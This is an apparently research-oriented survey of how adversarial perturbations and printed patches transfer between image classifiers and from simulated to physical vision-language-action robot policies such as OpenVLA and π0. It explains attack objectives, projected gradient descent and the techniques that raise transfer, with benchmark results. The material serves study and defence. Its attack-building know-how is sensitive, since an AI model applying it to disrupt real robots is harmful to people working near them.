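# Transfer of adversarial attacks between model architectures and from simulators to physical robots

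## Background: perturbations, robot policies and simulators

Adversarial attacks are deliberate changes to a machine-learning model's input that make the model fail. On images, the change can be faint noise over the whole picture or a bright sticker in one corner. An optimisation procedure computes the change from the internals of one particular model. Someone who wants to disrupt a warehouse robot will rarely have a copy of that robot's model, but they may well have a similar public model and a simulator. A pattern that works on the public model in simulation may or may not transfer to the real robot.

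Researchers first studied the transfer of adversarial attacks with image classifiers, then with road signs and cars, and since 2024 with robot arms that follow written instructions. Much of the evidence on robot arms comes from simulators. To judge that evidence, a reader needs to know what the attacker optimises, how a robot model turns a picture into a movement, and what a simulator leaves out.

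### What the attacker optimises

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), files these attacks under evasion: the attacker leaves the trained model alone and modifies its input, producing an "adversarial example" that resembles the original but changes the model's prediction. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the image, $y$ for the right answer and $l$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

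$$\max_{\delta}\; l\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p<\varepsilon .$$

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses this form. Without the limit $\varepsilon$, the attacker could replace the image with a different one. If $p=\infty$, $\varepsilon$ is the most any single pixel value may change, and when it is small, a person sees no difference.

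A common way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent, the method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attacker moves all pixels a little that way, pulls the result back inside the limit if it has strayed outside, and repeats. (The 2017 paper had a defensive purpose: its authors trained networks on the perturbed images to harden them.)

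Invisible noise is hard to apply to a physical scene. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, printed or pasted, that may take any colours but must stay within a small area. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the patched frame as

$$\tilde{x}=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot R(\delta;T),$$

where the mask $M$ equals 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $R(\delta;T)$ is the pattern after a random shift, rotation and skew $T$. The attacker then maximises the average harm over many images and many draws of $T$, keeping the patch's area below a budget. Averaging over random views in this way goes by the name of expectation over transformation, and its aim is a single pattern that keeps working as the viewpoint changes.

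An attack is untargeted if any wrong output will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests both kinds on robot models. One of its untargeted objectives pushes the arm's commands as far as possible from the correct ones. Its targeted objective raises the probability of a command chosen in advance, such as no movement along one axis.

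Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, though a black-box attacker may be able to send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. They may, for example, know the architecture but not the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. The weights matter most because the attacker uses them to compute the gradient. An attacker who lacks the victim model's weights can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model whose weights are available, then try it on the victim. This attack is white-box on the surrogate but black-box on the victim. If the victim fails too, the perturbation has transferred.

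### From a camera frame to an arm movement

A robot policy picks the robot's next action from its sensor readings. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy made by taking a vision-language model, the kind of network that answers questions about pictures, and training it further on robot recordings. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents a VLA of the same name with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 recorded episodes of real robots. A later review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), describes it as the first fully open-source VLA of that size. Anyone can download the weights and compute gradients through them, which makes OpenVLA a convenient surrogate.

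Suppose a fixed camera films a table and the instruction is "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". OpenVLA takes the frame at 224 by 224 pixels. Its vision encoder runs two networks side by side, DINOv2 for spatial detail and SigLIP for meaning. The encoder divides the image into 256 tiles and describes each one with a long list of numbers. Engineers also call these tiles patches, but they are unrelated to adversarial patches. A small two-layer network called a projector then converts each description into the format that the language model uses for words.

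The language model, Llama 2, receives the 256 picture tokens together with the tokens of the instruction. A token is one slot in the sequence the model processes, and later slots can use information from all the earlier ones. A sticker at the edge of the table can therefore affect every part of the command, even though it covers only a few tiles.

The last stage is the action head, which turns internal features into movement. OpenVLA has no separate network for this. It repurposes the 256 least used entries in Llama's vocabulary as positions on a scale. The model emits seven of these action tokens, one after another, and software converts them into the seven numbers of an arm command. Three shift the gripper along the x-, y- and z-axes, three rotate it about those axes, and the last opens or closes it. For each number, the scale divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the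 training movements into 256 equal bins. If that range runs from −1 to +1, bin 192 (counting from 0) means about +0.5. After the arm moves, the camera delivers a new frame and the process repeats, roughly four to six times a second depending on the graphics chip.

Neighbouring bins differ by less than 0.01 on that scale. Wang and colleagues point out that an attack shifting the output only to the next bin hardly changes the movement, although the same shift would count as an error in a classifier. Repetition helps the attacker. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains that OpenVLA uses only the current frame and keeps no record of earlier ones. A patch that stays in view can therefore distort every command, and each command starts from wherever the previous error left the arm.

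### Tokens, continuous numbers and flow matching

Some VLAs do without action tokens. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, joined a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model called PaliGemma to an action head of 300 million parameters. The result, π0, is a flow-matching policy: it produces movements by refining random noise over several steps. It begins with a block of noise the size of a plan for the next 50 commands. From the camera images, the instruction, the joint angles and the current state of the block, the network computes the direction that brings the numbers closer to a plausible movement. The block takes a small step that way:

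$$A^{\tau+0.1}=A^{\tau}+0.1\,v(A^{\tau},o).$$

Here $A$ is the block of numbers, $o$ is everything the robot observes, $v$ is the computed direction, and $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished plan). Ten steps are enough to cover this range.

OpenVLA assigns a probability to every bin, and an attacker can raise or lower those probabilities. π0 has no bins, and its output depends on the random starting noise as well as on the image. A patch computed to change OpenVLA's tokens can therefore only work on π0 through similarities in how the two models process the image at earlier stages.

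OpenVLA-OFT is a much closer relative. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, took the trained OpenVLA and changed how it produces actions: a small network now outputs continuous numbers, and one pass yields eight commands in the simulated tasks. They also gave the full version a second camera on the robot's wrist and a reading of the robot's own state. The failure rate is the share of episodes in which the robot does not finish its task. Without any attack, the success rates that Kim and colleagues list translate into these averages on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks:

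| Model | How it produces movement | Commands per plan | Failure rate without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | picks one of 256 bins for each number | 1 | 23.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | outputs continuous numbers in one pass | 8 | 2.9% |
| π0 | refines random noise in ten steps | 50 in the original design | 5.8% |

The comparison slightly favors OpenVLA-OFT because OpenVLA had only the fixed camera. With that camera alone, OpenVLA-OFT fails in 4.7% of episodes, so most of the improvement comes from the new way of producing actions.

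Transfer to an "unseen" model means less if that model is closely related to the one used to build the attack. OpenVLA-OFT inherits its encoder and language model from OpenVLA. π0 has a different backbone, training data and training method, so a patch that carries over from OpenVLA to π0 shows much broader transfer. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) finds that recent VLAs still use either discrete tokens or diffusion and flow matching, mostly on backbones of 2 to 4 billion parameters. These backbones are smaller than OpenVLA's, so a result on OpenVLA is evidence about newer robots only to the extent that attacks transfer.

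### LIBERO and BridgeData V2

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built their simulator to study how a robot keeps old skills while it learns new ones. Security was not the purpose. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the simulated arm. VLA papers usually take four suites of ten tasks:

- Spatial: the robot must put a bowl on a plate, choosing between two identical bowls by their location.
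- Object: each task asks it to pick up and place a different object.
- Goal: the objects and the layout stay the same while the instruction changes.
- Long: the tasks take many steps.

Developers often fine-tune a separate copy of OpenVLA on each LIBERO suite, meaning that they train it a little further on that suite's demonstrations. "OpenVLA on LIBERO" then refers to four related models, and a patch made for the Long copy that also works on the Spatial copy has transferred between models in a modest sense.

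An episode succeeds when the simulator finds that every goal condition is met. Wang and colleagues count it as a failure if the robot runs out of time. The failure rate therefore doesn't measure danger, since hovering over the soup can and slamming into the table both count as failures.

*BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) contains 60,096 trajectories recorded on a real WidowX 250, a low-cost robot arm, in 24 environments, many of them toy kitchens. People steered the arm in 50,365 of these, and a script produced the rest. The trajectories cover 13 skills, from pushing and stacking to folding cloth. They give an attacker real camera images and the correct seven-number action for each moment. But the recorded images don't change in response to the model's actions. If a patch makes the model move the arm left, the next frame still shows the arm where it went during recording.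 The attacker therefore needs a simulator or a physical arm to find out whether the model's errors make the task fail.

### What a simulator leaves out

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well the same policy performs in each. For attacks, the sim-to-real gap consists of the differences between the two environments that change how a model or a patch performs.

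Some differences between simulation and reality affect the camera image. Fast simulators simplify surfaces and light and assume an ideal pinhole camera, without lens flare, colour fringes or rolling-shutter distortion. Real light varies over the day and causes glare on glossy paper. Printers add further error because they cannot reproduce every colour a screen can. In the patched-frame formula of Lu and colleagues, the pattern is randomly shifted, rotated and skewed, but it overwrites pixels in the finished image, so the model receives the colours that the optimiser chose. Ink, paper, room light and the lens all change how a printed patch looks before it reaches the model.

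Other differences take effect after the model has issued its command. Contact is hard to simulate because real materials deform and friction changes as things slide, while simulators often use point contacts and simple friction rules. Messages between computer and robot arrive late or get lost. Low-level control between the policy and the motors may also smooth or cap a command in ways the manufacturer does not disclose, so a violent command might reach the joints much weaker than the model issued it. But these differences do not always protect the robot. A deviation of a few millimetres that a simulated grasp tolerates may be enough to make a real gripper drop the can.

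### Three tests that get confused

In a model-to-model test, the attacker computes a patch on the surrogate model and tries it on the victim model under otherwise similar conditions, usually in the same simulator. Success means that the two networks share a weakness, but the test does not measure how printing, a real camera or a robot's motors would affect the attack.

In a real-to-sim test, researchers compute an attack on real camera images and test it in a simulator. Wang and colleagues computed patches on BridgeData V2 with the original OpenVLA and tested them in LIBERO, and Lu and colleagues followed the same plan. Both papers label these results "physical", though the tests involve no physical robot. The victim models are versions trained on LIBERO, so the model usually changes along with the images, and either change could explain a weaker patch.

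Only a test from simulator to physical robot exposes the patch to the whole gap between the two, because somebody has to print it, put it in front of a real camera and let a real arm move. Such trials are slow, so researchers run few of them. Wang and colleagues ran 100 trials on a physical UR10e arm, compared with 500 simulated episodes for each LIBERO suite. The 100 trials are separate from the tables they call "physical".

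### Reading a failure rate

Robots fail without any help from an attacker, and some tasks are much harder than others. Wang and colleagues report how often the OpenVLA copies fail with no patch and with a patch of plain random noise:

| LIBERO suite | No patch | Random-noise patch |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3% | 28.8% |
| Object | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| Goal | 20.8% | 21.0% |
| Long | 46.3% | 48.4% |
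| Average | 23.5% | 28.3% |

If 50% of episodes fail under a patch, the patch is a serious attack on Object, where that is 38 points above the clean failure rate. On Long, 50% is less than 4 points above the clean rate and less than 2 points above the rate under random noise. Chance alone can shift a measured rate by more than that, because at a true rate near 50% the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way with 500 episodes and about 10 points with 100.

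The random-noise column controls for the possibility that any odd sticker might confuse the robot. On Spatial, noise nearly doubles the failure rate, with large differences between tasks. An adversarial pattern has to raise the failure rate by more than noise does, because only the excess shows that the optimisation had an effect. Noise is a fairly weak control, and an ordinary printed picture of the same size would be stricter.

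On a physical robot, both baselines must be measured with the same arm, table and camera as the attack. The sim-to-real gap can also make an unattacked policy fail more often, so using a clean rate from LIBERO would wrongly attribute those failures to the patch.

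## Image classifiers: why attacks transfer and how transfer is raised

Researchers first noticed transfer in image classifiers, and most of what they know about its causes comes from studying them. The experiments are inexpensive and involve no printer, camera or motor, so if an attack works less well on another model, the change of model is the cause. The error rate, the share of pictures that the victim model labels wrongly, corresponds to a robot's failure rate. Many studies keep only pictures that every model in the test labels correctly, so the error rate without an attack is zero.

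### The first observations

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) credits the discovery of transfer to Szegedy and colleagues (2013), Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) and Papernot and colleagues (2016). Papernot's group also used transfer to attack a model whose internals are hidden. The attacker sends pictures to the victim model, trains a local model on its answers, and computes the perturbation on the local model. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that random noise doesn't usually fool a classifier, so transfer can't be explained just by damage to the picture.

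Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, ran the first extensive test with large networks on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Untargeted perturbations that transferred were easy to find, but targeted ones almost never kept their target. A perturbation that made the surrogate classify a dog as a bus might well make the victim misclassify the dog, but hardly ever as a bus. Liu and colleagues then computed perturbations on several surrogates at once, and a large share of the targeted ones transferred with their target. Pictures made this way also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model they had no inside information about.

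Untargeted attacks are easier than targeted ones because they can succeed by moving an image in any of the many directions that lead away from the right answer. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a targeted attack must move it in one particular direction, and that the perturbation then has to carry features of the target class. The two kinds of success may therefore depend on different factors, and a high untargeted success rate is weak evidence that an attacker can choose the outcome.

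### Aligned gradients

Suppose the surrogate and the victim are both linear classifiers. Each multiplies the pixel values by a list of weights, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. Write the weights as vectors $w_s$ and $w_v$, scale both to length 1, and call the angle between them $\theta$. For a picture $x$ of a cat, the victim's total $m=w_v\cdot x$ is its margin, the distance from $x$ to the boundary where the answer changes. The attacker has only the surrogate, so the best available move is a step of length $\varepsilon$ straight against $w_s$, which is the direction in which the surrogate's loss rises fastest. The victim's total becomes

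$$w_v\cdot(x-\varepsilon w_s)=m-\varepsilon\,(w_v\cdot w_s)=m-\varepsilon\cos\theta .$$

The step lowers the victim's margin by $\varepsilon\cos\theta$. With a margin of 1 and a cosine of 0.25, the attacker needs a step of 4 to reach the victim's boundary, while a white-box attacker, who has the victim's weights, would need a step of 1. If the test caps the step at 3, the white-box attack succeeds and the transferred one fails, even though the two models share a weakness. If the cosine is zero or negative, no step in this direction reaches the boundary.

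Even alignment as weak as a cosine of 0.25 is enough to make transfer work far better than noise. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, positive or negative. A random perturbation would need a step of nearly 400 to have the same effect as a step of 4 along the surrogate's gradient.

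Real classifiers are curved, and their gradients change from picture to picture. The usual measure is therefore an average. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compute each model's loss gradient on the same clean pictures, scale every gradient to length 1, and average the cosines:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat g_i(x_n)\cdot\hat g_j(x_n).$$

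They follow earlier work, which found that perturbations transfer more readily when this number is positive. The measure is limited because it compares the models only at the starting picture, while a multi-step attack moves away from it. It also counts every pixel, including those that hardly affect a model's output. It doesn't work for victim models with no usable gradient, such as one that first compresses the picture as a JPEG file.

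### Nearby boundaries and shared directions

To measure the distance between models' decision boundaries, Tramèr and colleagues trained several models on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. They moved away from a test picture in a chosen direction until one model, the surrogate, changed its answer, then measured how much further they had to go before the other, the victim, did too. For two neural networks, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 away on average in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two boundaries was 0.32. Going about a fifth further than the surrogate's boundary would therefore be enough, on average, to cross the victim's as well.

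The gap was also small in directions unrelated to an attack, such as the line from one digit to the nearest digit of another class. In most cases the boundaries of the two models were closer to each other than to the picture. When the victim was adversarially trained (trained on perturbed pictures), the gap doubled to 0.63, which is still small compared with the step of 5 that the attacker could take. The gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger when the surrogate was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, probably because it was trained to separate each digit from all the others in turn.

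They also asked how many separate directions lead to a transferable error. The gradient is only the steepest direction. A step at an angle to it raises the loss more slowly, but may still raise it enough. Suppose that a direction counts as adversarial if the loss rises along it at least $\alpha$ times as fast as along the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues prove that the largest possible number of mutually perpendicular directions of this kind is

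$$k=\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\right\rfloor ,$$

as long as the picture has at least that many pixel values. If a fifth of the steepest rate is enough, there is room for 25. Their procedure builds such a set on the surrogate and then tries every direction on the victim.

If many directions fool each of two models, some are likely to fool both. For two fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from all units of the previous layer, the procedure found an average of 44.28 directions per picture that fooled the surrogate, and an average of 24.87 of these also fooled the victim. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate in 99% of cases and the victim in 89%.

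This experiment is the source of the estimate that adversarial examples share a space of about 25 dimensions. It gives good reason to think that shared directions exist, but the figure of 25 is specific to small networks, handwritten digits and a large step. For two convolutional networks, which are much closer to the models people use on photographs, the procedure found 15.18 directions, and only 2.24 transferred. The count also depends on the size of the step. Doubling the step halves the rate of increase that a direction needs, which roughly quadruples the number of directions that qualify.

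### Features that many models learn

Aligned gradients and nearby boundaries describe how two models are similar, but they don't explain why models with different designs become similar. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the cause lies in the training images, which contain patterns that predict the right label but that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse. Models learn these patterns because using them raises accuracy. Two networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses one of these patterns misleads both networks.

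An experiment by Tramèr and colleagues fits this account well because it uses a perturbation computed without any model. They took the 3s and 7s from MNIST, averaged the images in each class, and shifted each digit a fixed distance towards the other class's average. A person can still read the digits, though some show a faint trace of the other number.

| Model | Error rate without attack | Error rate after the push |
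|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.8% | 61% |
| Quadratic | 0.7% | 49% |
| Fully connected network | 0.7% | 57% |
| Convolutional network | 0.1% | 24% |

The attack used no surrogate model, so the shared weakness must come from the data. The paper's theorem guarantees some transfer when a model's internal features preserve the direction between the two averages. The convolutional network was the only one of the four models that did not meet the theorem's conditions, and it was also affected least.

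Tramèr and colleagues also built a case in which transfer disappears. On the ordinary 3s and 7s, perturbations passed between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every picture so that the two values had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The sign of the pixels' product then identified the digit, but only the quadratic model could compute that product. Both models remained easy to fool. Flipping the sign of this product fooled the quadratic model but did not affect the linear one, and the linear model's perturbation had no effect on the quadratic one. An attacker had to add the two perturbations together to fool both. Two accurate but fragile models therefore don't have to share their weak points. They did not settle whether ordinary photographs ever contain anything like the two pixels.

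Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested transfer on real photographs between two copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. One copy was trained normally and the other was trained adversarially to make it robust. Perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its full range, computed on the normal copy, fooled that copy every time but fooled the robust copy in only 0.4% of cases. Perturbations computed on the robust copy fooled the normal one in 5.6% of cases. The error rate without an attack was zero. The low transfer rate to the robust copy is partly due to its general resistance to attack, since even direct attacks on it succeeded only 32.2% of the time at this strength. Still, perturbations rarely transferred between networks of identical design, so what a network has learned seems to matter more than how it is built.

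### How attackers reduce overfitting

A perturbation computed on one network exploits both that network's quirks and properties it shares with other networks. Researchers call reliance on the quirks overfitting to the surrogate, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data. The analogy is useful because many methods for raising transfer are borrowed from those that help a network generalise to new images.

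The linear example shows how using several surrogates helps an attacker. Suppose each model's unit gradient has a part of length 0.5 that all models share and a private part unrelated to any other model's. Any two models' gradients then have a cosine of 0.25, as before. If the attacker averages the gradients of four surrogates, the shared part stays at 0.5, while the private parts partly cancel and shrink to half their length. The cosine between the average and the victim's gradient rises to 0.38, and the necessary step drops from 4 to about 2.6. Adding more surrogates brings the step closer to 2 but never below it, because averaging surrogates does not reduce the private part of the victim's gradient.

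Liu and colleagues did this with real networks. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives their objective for a targeted attack as

$$\min_{x'}\;-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i J_i(x',l')\Big)+\lambda\|x'-x\| ,$$

where $J_i$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to the target label $l'$, the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and the last term keeps the picture close to the original. The surrogates have to differ for this to work. One cheap method, called Ghost Networks, makes its ensemble out of a single network by randomly switching parts of it off. In a benchmark of more than 100 attacks by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the victim ViT, a vision transformer, mislabelled 18.2% of the Ghost pictures. With four different convolutional networks as surrogates the figure was 32.2%. (Both figures include pictures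 that ViT gets wrong anyway, at most about 7.5%, its error rate under the weakest attacks.)

*Momentum and smoother gradients.* Plain projected gradient descent follows the surrogate's gradient at each step, including every local bump. With momentum, the attacker keeps a running total of past gradients and moves along that:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x l}{\|\nabla_x l\|_1}.$$

With momentum, gradient directions that recur across steps build up, while those that flip back and forth cancel. Later methods also average the gradient over points near the current picture. Some search for flat regions, where the surrogate's loss stays high at nearby points, because a victim with a slightly different loss surface should then probably have a high loss there too. Momentum attacks can still overfit to the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues found that they reached their best transfer within ten steps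 and that further steps could make it worse.

*Random input changes.* Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, proposed varying the picture during the attack. Before each gradient computation, their method (usually called DI) may shrink or enlarge the picture at random and pad the edges. As Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, formulate it, the attacker maximises

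$$\mathbb{E}_T\; l\big(f_s(T(x+\delta)),\,y\big),$$

where $f_s$ is the surrogate and $T$ a random change. This is expectation over transformation put to a different use: the changes stand in for other models, which will react to the same pixels differently, and not for other camera views. Changing the picture more often raises transfer and costs a little success on the surrogate itself, which is what one would expect if the method removes quirks. Other versions shift the picture, dim it, add noise or mix in a second picture.

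*Feature-level objectives.* The last layers of a classifier are specialised for its own list of labels, while the middle layers respond to textures and object parts that other networks also detect. A feature-level attack makes the perturbed image's middle-layer features differ from the original's, and the misclassification results from that change. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks on the middle layers transferred best and attacks on the last layer transferred much worse than those on the early layers. Disturbing only the features on which the decision depends also helped. An attack that used only the plain distance between features did worse than projected gradient descent. UPA-RFAS, the attack on robot policies by Lu and colleagues, uses a feature-level objective.

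The early feature-level paper *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* adds a penalty on differences between neighboring pixels in the perturbation. Convolutions blur their input, which tends to remove fine-grained noise, so a smoother perturbation is more likely to work on a network it wasn't made for.

An attacker can also raise transfer by changing the surrogate, for example by using an adversarially trained network. Such a network ignores many of the fragile patterns, so fooling it requires changing sturdier ones, which ordinary networks also use. The surrogate doesn't have to classify well. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the best transfer to DenseNet-121 came from a ResNet-50 that the attack had modified until it labelled only 34.9% of clean pictures correctly. Its outputs were also less similar to the victim's than those of the unmodified ResNet-50. This result suggests that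 an attacker can't choose a surrogate only by how closely its answers match the victim's.

Another family of attacks trains a separate network, called a generator, to produce perturbations. These perturbations transfer very well, and a generator tends to produce nearly the same pattern for every picture. When one generator, CDA, perturbed the pictures, the victim model labelled almost all of them "harp".

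### Between convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture and builds up from local detail. A vision transformer cuts the picture into tiles and lets every tile exchange information with all the others, which is how both of OpenVLA's encoders work. Transfer from the first design to the second is a stiffer test than transfer between two convolutional networks. Zhao and colleagues computed attacks on ResNet-50 with a limit of 16/255 and got these error rates on three victims:

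| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | Inception-v3 (convolutional) | ViT (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Projected gradient descent | 79.6% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| Momentum (MI) | 85.7% | 55.8% | 31.4% |
| Random resizing (DI) | 99.0% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| Important features (FIA) | 97.5% | 88.4% | 61.8% |
| Adversarially trained surrogate (RFA) | 77.7% | 81.1% | 73.3% |
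| Trained generator (CDA) | 99.2% | 97.8% | 82.1% |

Random resizing makes the attack transfer almost fully to DenseNet-121, but almost two thirds of the pictures still don't fool ViT. Compared with the baseline attack, the adversarially trained surrogate gives a slightly lower error rate on DenseNet-121 and more than triples the error rate on ViT. A second robust surrogate produced error rates of 99.1% on DenseNet-121 and 63.1% on ViT. It seems to have been hardened more lightly, since it still labelled 96.4% of clean pictures correctly. Slight robustness in the surrogate thus helped against both kinds of victim, while strong robustness helped only when the victim was very different from the surrogate. Inception-v3 is also convolutional but resists the attacks more than DenseNet-121 does, so the difference between convolutional networks and transformers doesn't fully explain how well attacks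 transfer.

Transfer in the opposite direction, from transformers to convolutional networks, looks easier. Wang, Ge and colleagues tested attacks designed for transformers, using ViT as the surrogate. One of these, TGR, damps extreme gradients inside the transformer. It produced error rates of 57.9% to 80.3% on four convolutional networks and 61.3% to 75.1% on three other transformers, and both groups averaged about 69%. LL2S, the strongest method of this type, averaged 84% on the convolutional networks and 86% on the transformers. These figures again include images that the target models misclassify without an attack.

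Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, which tested ten networks, each as both surrogate and victim. Transformers generally made better surrogates than traditional convolutional networks for methods that alter how the gradient is computed. This suggests that an attacker who doesn't know the victim's design would do better to start from a transformer, but much of the literature still computes its adversarial examples only on ResNet-50.

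### Which gains survive an equal comparison

Nearly every paper that introduces a new method reports that it outperforms earlier ones. Several groups have rerun the methods under the same conditions and found that some of these gains disappear.

The clearest case concerns random input changes. Newer methods compute the gradient on several altered copies of the picture at every step, but the papers introducing them often compared them with DI, the oldest method of the family, running on a single copy. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the effect with Inception-v3 as surrogate and ResNet-50 as victim. VT, a later noise-based method, fooled the victim on 68.6% of pictures with 20 copies, while DI fooled it on 65.4% with one copy and 76.5% with 20. At equal numbers of copies, DI beat all four newer methods in the test. Zhao and colleagues explain this by how strongly each change disturbs the surrogate's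 output, and DI's random resizing disturbs it by far the most. The explanation is plausible, but five methods are very little evidence for it.

VT and another of those successors rank above DI in the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues. The benchmark uses the same pictures, pixel limit and number of steps for all untargeted attacks, but the methods still differ in how many gradients they compute per step, which probably explains why the order is reversed. Wang, Ge and colleagues ask that future papers report how much computation the attacks use.

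Momentum helps in every comparison. It raised ViT's error rate from 21.2% to 31.4% in tests by Zhao and colleagues and from 7.5% to 14.5% in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues. Refinements to momentum matter much less. Li and colleagues combined three versions of it with the best set of input changes, and the victim models' average accuracy was 42.42%, 42.45% and 42.46%. Adding more input changes usually helped, but two popular ones weakened the best combination.

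Averaging over several surrogate models also improves transfer. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, a momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone gave an average error rate of 23% on four transformers. Averaging over four convolutional surrogates raised this to 54%. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that methods which adjust the weight of each surrogate outperform equal weights, but their results give little support for this. Two such methods also reached 54% on the transformers, and a third method, designed to align the surrogates' gradients, reached only 40%. Only an approach that draws many varied surrogates from a fine-tuned network was clearly better, at 71%.

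Feature-level objectives have a more mixed record. FIA, which targets the important features, raised transfer to ViT from 21.2% to 61.8% in the table above. In the 2026 benchmark it reached only 12.6% on ViT, less than momentum alone. Zhao and colleagues ran it for 50 steps, while the benchmark used 10. The networks' trained weights may also have differed, which could matter because newer versions of ResNet are harder to attack. Neither study isolates the cause. BFA, a later feature-level method, reached 52.7% in the benchmark, so the approach can still work, but its benefit seems to depend heavily on the settings.

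The limit on the perturbation changes the picture most. Most of these studies allow 16/255, which is often visible. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran seven attacks from ResNet-50 at that limit and again at 4/255. The victims were two modern transformers and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network of recent design, and without an attack all of them labelled every picture correctly. The table gives their average error rate, and in the last column the share of pictures that received the label the attacker wanted:

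| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| BFA (features) | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| MEF (flat regions) | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| OPS (many random changes) | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

Wang, Zheng and colleagues interpret the fall from 71.9% to 14.3% as a sign that large perturbations succeed partly by damaging the picture rather than by exploiting a shared weakness. They may be right, but a smaller limit would lower transfer anyway. In the linear example, a cap on the step makes the transferred attack fail first, even when the alignment is real. Plain gradient descent could also change every pixel by 16/255 but succeeded only 6.2% of the time, so distortion of that size isn't enough by itself. The right control would be random patterns with the same coarse texture as the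 OPS perturbations. The table does show that OPS is still the best of the seven attacks at the stricter limit, where it succeeds on at most about one picture in seven.

The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the method. With an adversarially trained transformer, Swin-B, as the surrogate, plain gradient descent at 16/255 fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time, more than any of the specialised attacks did with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The four victims included an ordinary Swin-B, and the average without it is 73%. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) models a game in which attacker and defender each choose their model. Allowing the attacker to use defended surrogates, rather than only undefended ones, made the expected loss of accuracy 2.15 times as large on ImageNet and 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10, a smaller image set.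 Benchmarks that always compute attacks on an undefended network therefore understate what an attacker can do.

Other faults in testing also inflate reported success rates. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) retested 12 methods on 18 models of four types, because earlier papers had mostly tested transfer between convolutional networks. The ranking of the methods changed, and no perturbed picture fooled all the popular models. Li and colleagues found that many papers skip the resizing and cropping that a deployed classifier applies to its input. Restoring these steps lowered the average error rate under a basic attack from 13.8% to 12.2%, compared with zero when there was no attack. Some papers also test pictures with fractional pixel values that no image file could store.

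Careful benchmarks can report very different transfer rates for the same attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues report that OPS attacks crafted on ResNet-50, with perturbations of up to 16/255, cause a 90.6% error rate on ViT. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report 65.0% for the same architectures and perturbation limit, although they took their attack code from the first group's public library. Images that ViT misclassifies without an attack explain at most a few points of the gap. The rest presumably comes from differently trained versions of ViT, so a transfer rate describes a particular pair of trained networks more than a pair of architectures.

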